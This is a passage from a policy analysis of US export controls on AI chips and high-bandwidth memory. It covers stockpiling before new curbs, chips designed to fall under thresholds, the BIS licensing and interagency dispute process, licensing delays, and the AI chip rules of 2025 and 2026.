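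Leaks had started the buying much earlier. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) cited unnamed sources who said Huawei, Baidu and others had been stockpiling since the start of the year. One source said China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half. TrendForce's *Chinese Tech Giants Reportedly Stockpile Samsung's HBM ahead of Potential U.S. Restrictions* (2024) reported in August that the control might come by the end of the month. The buyers mainly wanted HBM2E, an older type, according to Asia Times.

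SemiAnalysis traced 11.4 million stacks of the stockpile to Samsung. If 7 million left in the final month, no more than 4.4 million left in all the months before it, even though buyers already knew from the leaks what was coming. The official window therefore seems to have affected shipments more than the leaks did, though the two probably worked together. HBM takes months to make, so Samsung must have had most of the 7 million stacks finished or in production before 2 December. The leaks would have encouraged buyers to order them, and the compliance date then gave Samsung a last chance to deliver. Some of the stacks would have gone to China even without the control, since Huawei was increasing its chip production. The 7 million figure is one firm's estimate, which customs records have not confirmed.

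### Chips designed to fit the limits

A company can use a published threshold as a design target. When BIS first controlled advanced chips in October 2022, a chip needed a license for China only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure of computing power now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS expected slow connections to make a chip much less useful for training large AI models, because companies train them on thousands of chips at once.

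Nvidia kept the computing power of its two best chips but slowed the connections. It announced the A800, a version of the A100, within about a month of the rule, and later sold the H800, a version of the H100. The table uses the large-server versions and the speed of NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips.

| Chip | TPP | NVLink speed (GB per second) | License for China under the October 2022 limits? | Under the October 2023 limits? |
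|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |

Nvidia could sell the H800 to China without a license but needed one for the A100, even though the H800 had more than three times the computing power. The H800's slower connections proved manageable. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

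In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed criterion, so computing power alone could trigger the license requirement. Any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license, which covered both the A800 and the H800. BIS also added limits on performance density and a lower tier of chips that exporters could often send to China if they notified BIS 25 days ahead.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. At the H20's density of about 2.9, the lower tier covers only chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, and the H20's is 2,368. The tier covers less powerful chips only if their density is at least 3.2. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20 through a letter to Nvidia that covered chips matching the H20's memory or connection speeds. The published entry set no limit on either speed.

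More secrecy before October 2022 would not have prevented the A800, because BIS had not proposed that month's limits or taken comments on them. The August 2022 letter that restricted the A100 and H100 also covered future Nvidia chips that reached roughly the A100's level in both computing power and connection speed, so Nvidia knew the approximate limits before the public did. Exporters have to know a limit to obey it, and that knowledge also lets them design products that stay below it.

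BIS could have avoided the problem only by choosing a better measure, and public comment might have helped with that. An outside engineer could have asked what would happen if a designer cut the connection speed and changed nothing else. But the people best able to answer worked for companies that stood to profit from the gap. A vaguer limit would have been harder to design around but would have left honest exporters unsure which chips they could sell.

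### Partial remedies

Governments have several ways to get some of the benefits of comment without giving buyers a long warning.

**Taking comments after a rule takes effect** leaves no time for stockpiling, but companies must live with any mistake until the government corrects it. If the 2015 intrusion software rule had been issued this way, engineers could have needed licenses for months to fix flaws that attackers were already using. A mistake in a chip threshold mostly delays sales. Given that tradeoff, BIS's main use of this method for chips has worked reasonably well, although BIS took a year to close the gap that allowed exports of the A800 and H800.

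Confidential consultation can catch errors early, but only if officials ask the right people and show them the final wording. BIS's advisory committees failed to catch the intrusion software error, and in a 2017 letter sent through Privacy International, civil society groups blamed "an opaque consultation process". The US delegation later took technical experts from the security industry to Wassenaar, and the 2017 changes dealt with the main complaint. Consultation is riskier for goods that companies can stockpile. Asking Samsung about a planned HBM control, for instance, would have given the largest supplier to Chinese buyers a reason to ship quickly.

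A short notice period weakens controls on some goods more than others. A month is too short for a Chinese chipmaker to order and receive a new lithography machine, though notice may speed up delivery of one that is nearly ready. It is long enough to fly millions of memory stacks out of a warehouse. The government can also cut a notice period short. BIS released the October 2023 chip rule a month before it was due to take effect, but six days later the government told Nvidia that the license requirement applied to its data-center chips immediately.

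**Savings clauses** let goods already in transit on a set date be delivered under the old rules. They protect exporters from having a shipment become illegal while it is at sea, and they limit stockpiling because a buyer can't use one for an order placed after the announcement. But the clause has to be narrow. The Dutch arrangement for existing licenses, for example, let ASML keep delivering for four months after the rule took effect. For HBM, BIS could have applied the control on 2 December and exempted only stacks that had already left the factory for a port or airport. Samsung's customers would have received those and little else, and BIS could still have taken comments on the technical limits afterwards.

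## How US agencies decide license applications and settle disputes

Exporters apply to BIS for licenses to export controlled items. Defense, Energy and State can review any application, and a department that objects can take the case as high as the president, though few cases get that far. President Clinton established this procedure in December 1995 with *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), better known as Executive Order 12981. The order sets a deadline for every stage below the president, but by 2026 some companies had been waiting more than a year for an answer.

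### The first 39 days

BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the EAR that governs licensing, starts the processing period when BIS enters a complete application in its system. BIS then has nine days to check the product's classification and take a first step. It can ask for missing information, tell the exporter that the sale doesn't need a license, decide the application itself or refer it to the reviewing agencies.

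The reviewing agencies don't want to see every application, and each can let BIS handle certain types alone. Defense mostly reviews items controlled for national security or regional stability reasons, and Energy mostly reviews those controlled for nuclear reasons. State's interests are wider and include missile technology, crime control and sanctions. State also chairs the interagency groups that discuss missile, nuclear, chemical and biological cases.

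A reviewing agency has 10 days to point out missing information and 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If it recommends denial, it must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. An agency that misses the 30-day deadline counts as having no objection.

If BIS intends to deny the license, it sends the applicant a letter explaining why, as far as national security allows. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS decides otherwise, the denial becomes final 45 days after the letter, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

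### When the departments disagree

A disagreement goes first to the Operating Committee, then to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy (ACEP), then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the president.

| Level | Who decides | Time to decide | Appeal to the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | The chair alone, with a few exceptions | 14 days | Within 5 days, by a Senate-confirmed official |
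| ACEP | Majority vote | 11 days | Within 5 days, by the head of the department |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 days | Within 5 days, by the head of the department |
| President | The president | No limit | None |

Together with the first 39 days, these periods add up to 90 days, the overall limit for resolving an application or sending it to the president. But the limit excludes several kinds of delay, such as time spent waiting for the applicant's answers, checking a buyer abroad or getting assurances from a foreign government, so an application can take much longer than 90 days without breaking the rule. The individual deadlines may be loose too. The regulation gives the Operating Committee's chair 14 days, but on its *Operating Committee* page, BIS promises a decision within 14 days only "on average".

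Commerce, Defense, Energy and State have seats at all three levels below the president. They send civil servants to the Operating Committee, officials of about assistant secretary rank to ACEP, and their cabinet secretaries to the Board. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA take part without a vote. Commerce chairs all three bodies. The Secretary of Commerce appoints a Commerce employee to chair the Operating Committee, and the department also has a separate representative there.

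The Operating Committee's chair considers the departments' views but doesn't need a majority to decide a case. Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, the committee may instead vote on cases about the hottest parts of jet engines, commercial communications satellites, and emerging or foundational technology. Congress added this last category in 2018, but BIS has put few technologies in it and restricted AI chips under its general powers, so the chair probably still decides most disputes over chips.

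### A disputed sale

Suppose a US company wants to sell a chipmaking tool to a Chinese factory. Commerce wants to approve the sale because a Japanese company offers a similar tool. Defense objects because it thinks the factory supplies the Chinese military. State agrees with Commerce, and Energy agrees with Defense. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the case goes like this:

- **Day 9:** BIS refers the application to the other departments.
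- **Day 39:** Defense and Energy recommend denial, and State recommends approval.
- **Day 53:** The Operating Committee's chair decides to approve the license.
- **Day 58:** A Senate-confirmed Defense official appeals in writing.
- **Day 69:** ACEP splits two to two.

If ACEP ties, the chair's decision stands, according to Bass Berry's *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, by Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021. Defense therefore loses, even though half the departments agreed with it. The Secretary of Defense has until day 74 to take the case to the Board. The Board votes by day 85, and the secretary has until day 90 to appeal to the president.

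Defense needs the support of both Energy and State to overturn the chair's approval at ACEP, while Commerce needs only one of them to uphold it. If the chair had refused the license, Commerce would have needed both to overturn the refusal. The chair's decision therefore counts for more than a single vote. An appeal also becomes harder to justify at each level, because a cabinet secretary has to decide whether one machine is worth a dispute with the Secretary of Commerce.

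### Adding and removing names on the Entity List

A different group, the End-User Review Committee, decides which foreign parties go on the Entity List. Commerce again chairs the committee, whose members come from the same four departments and, where appropriate, Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member can propose a change, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless all members agree to wait.

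The committee can add a name to the list by majority vote but can remove or modify an entry only unanimously. Defense can therefore stop the committee from removing a company, though it can't block a license on its own. The other departments can appeal to ACEP, where a majority is enough even for a removal. If ACEP or the Board fails to reach a majority on a listing, the case moves up a level, whereas in licensing the chair's decision stands by default.

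After a final decision, BIS can publish the change without another interagency review of the draft rule. The committee can also decide to notify a party individually through an "is informed" letter. A listed company can ask the committee to remove it from the list, but if the committee refuses, the company can't use BIS's ordinary appeals procedure.

These voting rules should make it easy to add names to the list, but additions also depend on whether the government wants to make them. BIS added 465 entries in 2023 and, by its own count, 142 in 2025. In a July 2026 letter to Commerce, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that BIS had added nobody since 9 October 2025. She cited a Reuters report that the government had held back from listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. The additions stopped the same month the United States and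 China agreed on their trade truce, and the truce is a more likely explanation than a sudden lack of majority votes.

### What the reviewing agencies couldn't see

The reviewing agencies can make good recommendations only if they know what BIS knows about the buyer. GAO found in June 2025, in its report GAO-25-107431, that they often lacked easy access to this information. It was spread across several systems:

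- BIS processed applications in an unclassified system that the other departments could use only occasionally.
- BIS sent them the applications through USXPORTS, a classified system that belongs to Defense.
- BIS kept its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a classified website, which only a few officials at Defense and Energy could open.
- BIS sent further information by classified email before meetings on disputed cases.

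BIS didn't upload the reports on buyers to USXPORTS. Energy officials told GAO that, as a result, they didn't always know a report existed and might not look for it.

Some officials recommended denying an application in order to start a formal dispute, because BIS would then share more information with everyone. This took up staff time on cases where the departments might not have disagreed. It also makes the number of disputes an unreliable measure of how often the departments really disagree.

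GAO also looked at conditions on licenses, such as limits on sending technology to China. Defense said that, on seven licenses, BIS had removed conditions the Operating Committee had already agreed to. The buyers were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere. Defense officials found out only when they looked up the old licenses as precedents for new applications.

BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven and said it had ultimately imposed conditions on the other two. It said that in three of the five cases the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made, and in two they covered items or uses that weren't part of the transaction. BIS relied on a memorandum it had sent to the reviewing agencies in 2014. Defense officials called the memorandum outdated and confusing, and said the leaders of both agencies agreed that it didn't let BIS remove conditions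 without consultation.

If BIS's description is accurate, the deletions may have done little harm. The more serious problem is that BIS made them without telling the departments that had negotiated the conditions. BIS said that in 2023 it agreed to send such disagreements through the dispute process. GAO pointed out that this might not help, because these seven cases had already been through that process. Seven licenses are a tiny share of the tens of thousands that BIS handles each year, and GAO didn't test a sample to find out how common the practice was.

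BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, but the division that handles licenses gained only one position, according to GAO. BIS had last planned its workforce as a whole in 2016, and it stopped mentioning that plan in its budget requests after fiscal 2017. In 2024 BIS made a new estimate of its needs, but it didn't give GAO the model it used.

GAO recommended that Commerce:

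1. write a long-term workforce plan for BIS
2. work with the reviewing agencies to give them access to all relevant information on each application
3. consult those agencies before changing conditions they had recommended
4. agree with them on clear written guidance for using conditions.

Commerce accepted all four GAO recommendations, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further. GAO still listed all four as open in April 2026. Commerce may have made some of the changes without reporting them, but it has given GAO no evidence that it did.

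### Does Commerce override the other departments?

In December 2023, Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the broader accusation that BIS "routinely ignores key input" from the security and foreign policy agencies. His 90-day review reached that conclusion, according to the committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023).

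The review reported that Operating Committee decisions made without consensus rose 60 percent over fiscal years 2017 to 2019, according to McClafferty and Mince's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for "Win-At-All-Costs" Approach* (2023). It cited this as evidence that Commerce was abusing its double role as chair and member to override objections, and called for a majority vote instead. It also blamed the committee's short deadlines, according to Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*. Stephen Coonen, a former Defense official, had made a similar complaint that May, arguing that some applications for China needed 90 days, 180 days or even a year of review instead of 30, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Completely Failing to Stop Sensitive Tech Exports to China* (2023).

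The review also alleged that, as of August 2021, BIS was approving 95 percent of applications to send China items on the control list for national security reasons. Mayer Brown's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Releases Report on 90-Day Review of BIS* (2024) adds that BIS approved licenses worth $60 billion for Huawei and $40 billion for the chipmaker SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. Huawei was already on the Entity List, and BIS added SMIC in December 2020.

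These figures don't show how often Commerce overrode other departments. A 60 percent rise could mean a few more cases or hundreds more, and it doesn't show which department lost. The approval figures include licenses that Defense also supported, perhaps with conditions.

The review's criticism of what happens before anyone applies for a license was stronger. BIS can decide that a product doesn't need a license, in which case the other departments may never see the transaction. ECRA requires Commerce to consult them about classifications, but only for items the departments have agreed are important enough. The dispute process can't correct a mistake about whether a license is required if nobody applies for one.

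Kim had answered the charge about the Operating Committee two years earlier, when Congress was considering a similar change. She wrote that the vast majority of the chair's decisions matched unanimous recommendations, and that when the chair did go against Defense, the facts or the regulations didn't support a denial. According to Bass Berry, only about 1 percent of applications traditionally went to the committee, and 5 to 10 percent of its decisions went on to ACEP. At fiscal 2023's volume of almost 38,000 applications, those rates would mean about 380 disputes and 20 to 40 appeals a year.

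Kim compared the chair to a judge who applies existing rules. In her view, a department that dislikes a rule should try to change it instead of fighting it case by case. A practical reason to let the chair decide alone is that four departments can easily split two to two. Without a tie-breaker, the applicant would have to wait while the case went to more senior officials.

Kim was defending her own decisions, and her low overall figures could hide frequent disputes over the most sensitive exports. She wrote that changes to the rules on Huawei, SMIC and military users had brought the committee a "massive number" of cases. A senior BIS official said in January 2024 that the October 2023 chip rules had also led to more disagreements and slower licensing for advanced chips and chipmaking tools, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving 'Many' Huawei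 Applications, Official Says* (2024). The low number of appeals could mean that departments accepted the chair's decisions, or that they couldn't get a senior official to sign an appeal within five days.

The most useful figure would be the number of times the chair approved a license that most of the departments opposed, but neither McCaul's critics nor his supporters have cited that figure.

Later events suggest that the voting rules matter less than who runs BIS. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 claims that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, or over 500 a year. BIS granted 16 in the last three quarters of 2025, under the same Operating Committee voting rules.

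### Slower decisions

BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal 2023. According to its fiscal 2025 report, the average was 60 days in calendar year 2024 and 62 in 2025. BIS calls this "expeditious" because it is below 90 days. But *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) reports that by January 2026, processing times had reached their highest level in more than 30 years.

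If BIS's figures are right, nearly all of the increase in average processing time came before the second Trump administration took office. The disputes over the 2023 chip rules probably contributed. But the average covers only completed applications, so one that has been pending for a year doesn't affect it yet. BIS also completed about 30,500 applications in 2025, 20 percent fewer than in fiscal 2023. A 43-day government shutdown explains part of the drop. A 15 percent fall in applications between 2024 and 2025, which a person familiar with BIS described to Bloomberg, may also have contributed.

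Companies report much longer waits. In early 2026 the think tank CSIS surveyed exporters through three technology trade associations and got 31 usable responses, about two-thirds of them from the chip industry. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56 percent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days. The median was 210 days for companies that named China as a main market and 135 for the others. CSIS warned that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond.

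The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies doing business in China, ran its own survey in July 2026, also with 31 respondents. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports that two-thirds had had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31 percent for one to two years. Thirty percent thought BIS followed its own procedures and deadlines to a great or moderate extent, while 47 percent thought other export control agencies did. With so few respondents, that gap amounts to about five companies.

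The council's members profit from faster approvals, so their estimates of lost sales should be read with particular caution. More than a third of companies reported losses of at least tens of millions of dollars, and 82 percent said foreign suppliers offered comparable products, but nobody checked these answers. The two surveys are still consistent with BIS's average if routine applications move fairly quickly while those for China wait for months.

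### The 2025 pause and its aftermath

Licensing slowed sharply in the first months of 2025. In February, the Semiconductor Industry Association told members that its sources said BIS had no formal hold in place, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). But the acting head of BIS had asked to review licenses, and officials had put some in "hold" status.

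A Bloomberg investigation from April 2026, reprinted in Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, went further, reporting that soon after the new administration took office, BIS told licensing officers to suspend all processing, and that the pause lasted for months. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and photos of an officer's written procedures, which are better evidence than the association's secondhand account.

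Chip licenses for US allies were also delayed. Bloomberg cited the association's figure of 76 days for licenses to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain in the first half of 2025. A person familiar with BIS replied that chips for allies need a license only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. These cases may be unusually difficult, so comparing them with the 38-day average for all exports probably exaggerates the slowdown.

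BIS then lost many of its experienced staff. Its headcount fell by 101, or 19 percent, after 2024. Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of the licensing and rulemaking division had left, including at least 15 licensing officers, and that ten of its twelve most senior posts had changed hands. Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 percent for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement.

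Senior officials also became more involved in individual cases. According to Bloomberg's sources, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license and had a computer system that let him block any of them. Earlier heads of BIS rarely commented on individual applications. The person familiar with BIS agreed that the administration had taken more control but denied that this had caused a backlog. A White House spokesman said the days of "rubberstamping" were over.

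Several companies in the CSIS survey said their China applications seemed to be stuck at the final stage, waiting for guidance from BIS's leaders. The dispute process doesn't help with this kind of delay, because a department has nothing to appeal until BIS makes a decision. A reviewing agency that misses its deadline loses its say in the decision, but BIS faces no such penalty. Exporters can't easily enforce the deadlines either, because Clinton's order gives nobody a right to sue the government.

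Congress has had little official information about the slowdown. ECRA requires Commerce to submit an annual report that includes processing times by 31 December. BIS published its fiscal 2025 report late, between April and July 2026. In July, Warren was still asking for the fiscal 2024 report, which was about nineteen months overdue. Congress therefore had no full report on the year in which BIS says most of the slowdown occurred. Warren also asked whether the Operating Committee, ACEP and the End-User Review Committee were still meeting regularly, and gave Commerce until 12 August to answer.

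## How agencies disagreed over AI chip rules in 2025 and 2026

Departments that disagree about a license can use a committee with deadlines and appeals. Disagreements about draft rules are less orderly and happen in private, so outsiders usually find out only if someone leaks the draft or complains in public. Both happened in 2025 and 2026, while the government was deciding who could buy or rent advanced AI chips.

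| Date | Policy | Known authors and reviewers | What the public saw | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | BIS; OIRA reviewed it | Full text, four months before most duties began | Invited after publication |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce that rule | Commerce | A press release | Not invited |
| July 2025 | Draft on Malaysia and Thailand | Commerce | Press reports | Not invited |
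| January 2026 | H200 rule | BIS; OIRA reviewed it | Full text, at about the time it took effect | Not invited |
| February 2026 | Draft requiring licenses worldwide | BIS; OIRA and other agencies reviewed it | A title on OIRA's website and press reports | Not invited |
| May 2026 | Guidance on companies with Chinese parents | BIS | Full text | Not invited |
| November 2026 | Data-center rule | Treasury and the National Security Council, according to BIS | Full text, three days before it took effect | Invited until 19 January 2027 |

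### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), covered advanced chips and the weights of certain closed AI models, whose developers keep the weights private. It required a license to export the most powerful chips to any country, with exceptions. Companies in 18 allied countries could buy chips fairly freely. Most other countries each had a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Data center operators could get separate allowances by qualifying as trusted buyers. These operators' basic security obligations would have begun in January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

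BIS invited comments until 15 May 2025, the day companies were due to start complying with most of the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) called the rule "uninformed by accurate data, market realities, and industry expertise". BIS had written that the rule would address only the starkest risks and leave most AI technology alone. The association replied that the rule covered a wide range of mainstream products, regardless of their intended use or the quantity bought. Its members sell these chips and had a lot of money at stake, but BIS had not published a proposed version for them to correct.

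On 13 May, two days before the comment period closed, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. Many commenters had wanted this, but BIS can't have read all the comments before deciding. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and from US partners and allies. Commerce promised a replacement but didn't fully explain what it would contain. The public saw no draft of the decision and doesn't know which other departments, if any, reviewed it. GAO later found that Commerce should have sent the non-enforcement policy to Congress before putting it into effect.

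Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Commerce had drafted a narrower rule. The draft would have required licenses for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand, because officials suspected that smugglers were sending chips through both countries to China. It would also have formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Commerce never published the draft or invited comments on it, and outsiders don't know which departments reviewed it. Both ideas reappeared in the November 2026 rule.

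### The H200 rule

The next published rule loosened controls. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, and on 15 January 2026 BIS issued a final rule to carry this out. BIS classed the rule as significant, so OIRA reviewed the draft.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited the easier, case-by-case license review to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above that of a product already on sale.

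Exporters also have to meet several conditions:

- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of those to customers in the United States.
- The exports must not delay any US customer's order.
- An independent US laboratory must check every shipment, though it can test a sample of the chips.
- The buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely.

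The supply conditions do more to protect American buyers from shortages than to keep computing power from the Chinese military. The rule therefore serves economic as well as security aims, and companies outside the chip industry might have offered useful comments if BIS had asked for them.

The easier review applied only to chips going directly from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers elsewhere. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one it owned in Malaysia.

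BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more license applications a year, though one application can cover many chips. The records that Brian Mast released in November 2026 listed approvals for more than 879,000 chips.

### The draft that the White House stopped

In February 2026, Commerce sent OIRA a draft that went in the opposite direction. It would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world. OIRA's website gave only the title, "AI Action Plan Implementation", but the contents soon leaked. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* reported that the draft was 129 pages long and was BIS's sixth version.

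A draft needs the Commerce secretary's signature before it can leave the department, according to Axios. But a White House official told Axios that this draft did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls. Someone in the industry called it "diffusion 2.0". Another administration official described it as a "very, very early set of ideas", which is hard to believe because it was the sixth version and had already gone to other agencies for review.

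The two sides may have been closer than these remarks suggest. The White House may have objected less to controlling sales than to a rule that looked like Biden's. Axios wrote that Trump saw chip exports as a bargaining tool and would probably want some control over how many chips each country received. A worldwide license requirement would have given him that control. Commerce said at the time that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach behind its agreements with Middle Eastern countries.

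On 13 March, a notice on OIRA's website showed that the interagency review of the draft rule had ended and that Commerce had withdrawn it. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the notice gave no other details. Chemical Facility Security News had listed the draft as a final rule, so BIS probably didn't plan to invite comments.

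OIRA's review worked roughly as it should. The White House found out that a department was about to publish a rule the president didn't want, and the draft went no further. But foreign buyers had spent more than a week reading press reports about a rule that might soon apply to them, and the official record never included the draft's contents or the reason it was dropped.

### The May 2026 guidance

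By spring 2026, companies were asking whether the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had also ended the November 2023 license requirement for advanced chips going to Chinese companies and their subsidiaries in other countries.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains how the doubt arose. The requirement originally covered both main classes of AI chip, 3A090.a and the less powerful 3A090.b. The AI Diffusion Rule moved only the part on 3A090.a chips into its worldwide license requirement, so exporters were less sure of the rules for the more powerful chips than for the weaker ones.

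In guidance issued on 31 May, BIS answered that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. It told legitimate data center operators that, "until further notice", they didn't have to stop using chips they already had. BIS published the full guidance but didn't invite comments or say whether other departments had reviewed it.

BIS's reasoning is consistent, since the requirement for 3A090.a chips was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing. But exporters couldn't have worked this out from the regulations, because the requirement now appeared only in text from the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS was enforcing only part of that text. When it published the November 2026 rule, BIS wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

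### What the November 2026 rule changed

The interim final rule published on 19 November 2026 ended this confusion by removing most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations. It kept a few parts, including a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The rule is 132 pages long, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), and companies had three days to read it before it took effect.

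The new control on data centers still applies after the chips are sold. If a data center starts providing computing power above the limit to companies from Macau or a D:5 country, its owner or operator needs a license, even if it had no part in the original sale. A data center that was already doing so must obtain a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

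That deadline could be hard to meet because the operator must have the license by then, not just have applied. BIS took an average of 62 days to process applications in 2025, and companies report much longer waits for applications involving China.

A data center can provide these customers with up to 757 H100s without a license, because the limit is 12,000,000 TPP and each H100 has a TPP of 15,832. Nvidia usually puts eight H100s in a server, so this is about 95 servers. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so its limit is also 757. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so its limit is 333.

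DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, 2.7 times the limit of 757. It reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months of work for 2,048 chips. At the same efficiency, 757 chips would need about five months. The limit would have slowed the training of a model like V3 but not prevented it, although developers of newer models generally use far more computing power.

An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings, because BIS adds up "linked data centers" that share work over a network. But a Chinese company might still be able to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. Morrison Foerster expects companies to comment on both the limit and the method of adding up data centers. The rule also removes a common exemption for foreign-made products. The EAR normally doesn't cover these products if US parts make up only a small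 share of their value, but under the new control even a small share is enough for the EAR to apply.

The Bureau of Industry and Security added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and warned other countries against tolerating evasion. It said possible consequences included new license requirements, a lower status in the US export control system and restrictions on imports from those countries, a trade measure outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

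Singapore responded on 16 November that it was a trusted business hub and did not condone companies using their links with it to get around other countries' laws. It said it was engaging with US authorities to review the details, Ang reported in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026). The statement suggests that Singapore had not seen the details much before the public did, although governments don't always reveal what they have discussed in private. Malaysia told its data centers to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, and analysts warned that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth.

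BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing data centers. It could still correct a serious mistake by then, but it is not required to.

### Why the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credited the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in its press release, which was very unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS gave no reason for the arrangement and didn't say whether Defense, Energy or State had reviewed the draft.

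BIS may still have done some of the work on the rule. Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was finishing it. The published text directs technical questions to a BIS official, and BIS will receive the comments. If a comment shows that the limit is in the wrong place, BIS may have to ask the Treasury or the National Security Council why they chose it.

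The best evidence about the reason comes from a public dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it takes its US export control duties extremely seriously. On 13 November, two days before BIS announced the rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the Treasury, Defense and State departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. He added, "But Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, 2026).

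Bessent's remark doesn't fit the formal procedure for the Entity List, in which any member of the End-User Review Committee can force a vote and a majority can add a name. If Treasury took part, it, Defense and State would have had three of the five votes. Either nobody forced a vote, or the vote went differently than Bessent's account implies, or Commerce didn't act on the result. The committee doesn't publish its votes, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

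Unnamed sources cited by Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, said that Commerce had held back for fear of escalating the trade war with China. The article also described a confrontation between the two secretaries, which Commerce denied had taken place. Trump gave some support to the explanation about China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, he acknowledged tension between the departments and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. "I understand both sides of it," Trump said.

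Commerce had not listed Megaspeed, but it said in a joint statement with the Justice Department that it had opened an investigation into the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Commerce agents then inspected Megaspeed's sites with the Singapore police, and the Justice Department took over the criminal case.

The dispute makes it plausible that the White House gave the rule to the Treasury because it had lost confidence in Commerce, or that Commerce wanted to make clear the rule was not its own. No official has confirmed either explanation. Bessent's interview can't have prompted the drafting, because a 132-page rule takes more than two days to write. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had earlier described a small group inside the administration working on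 it.

### The Affiliates Rule and the trade truce

The Affiliates Rule shows more clearly how trade negotiations can override a control. BIS published it as an interim final rule on 30 September 2025. Until then, the Entity List covered only the companies it named, so a listed company could often keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary.

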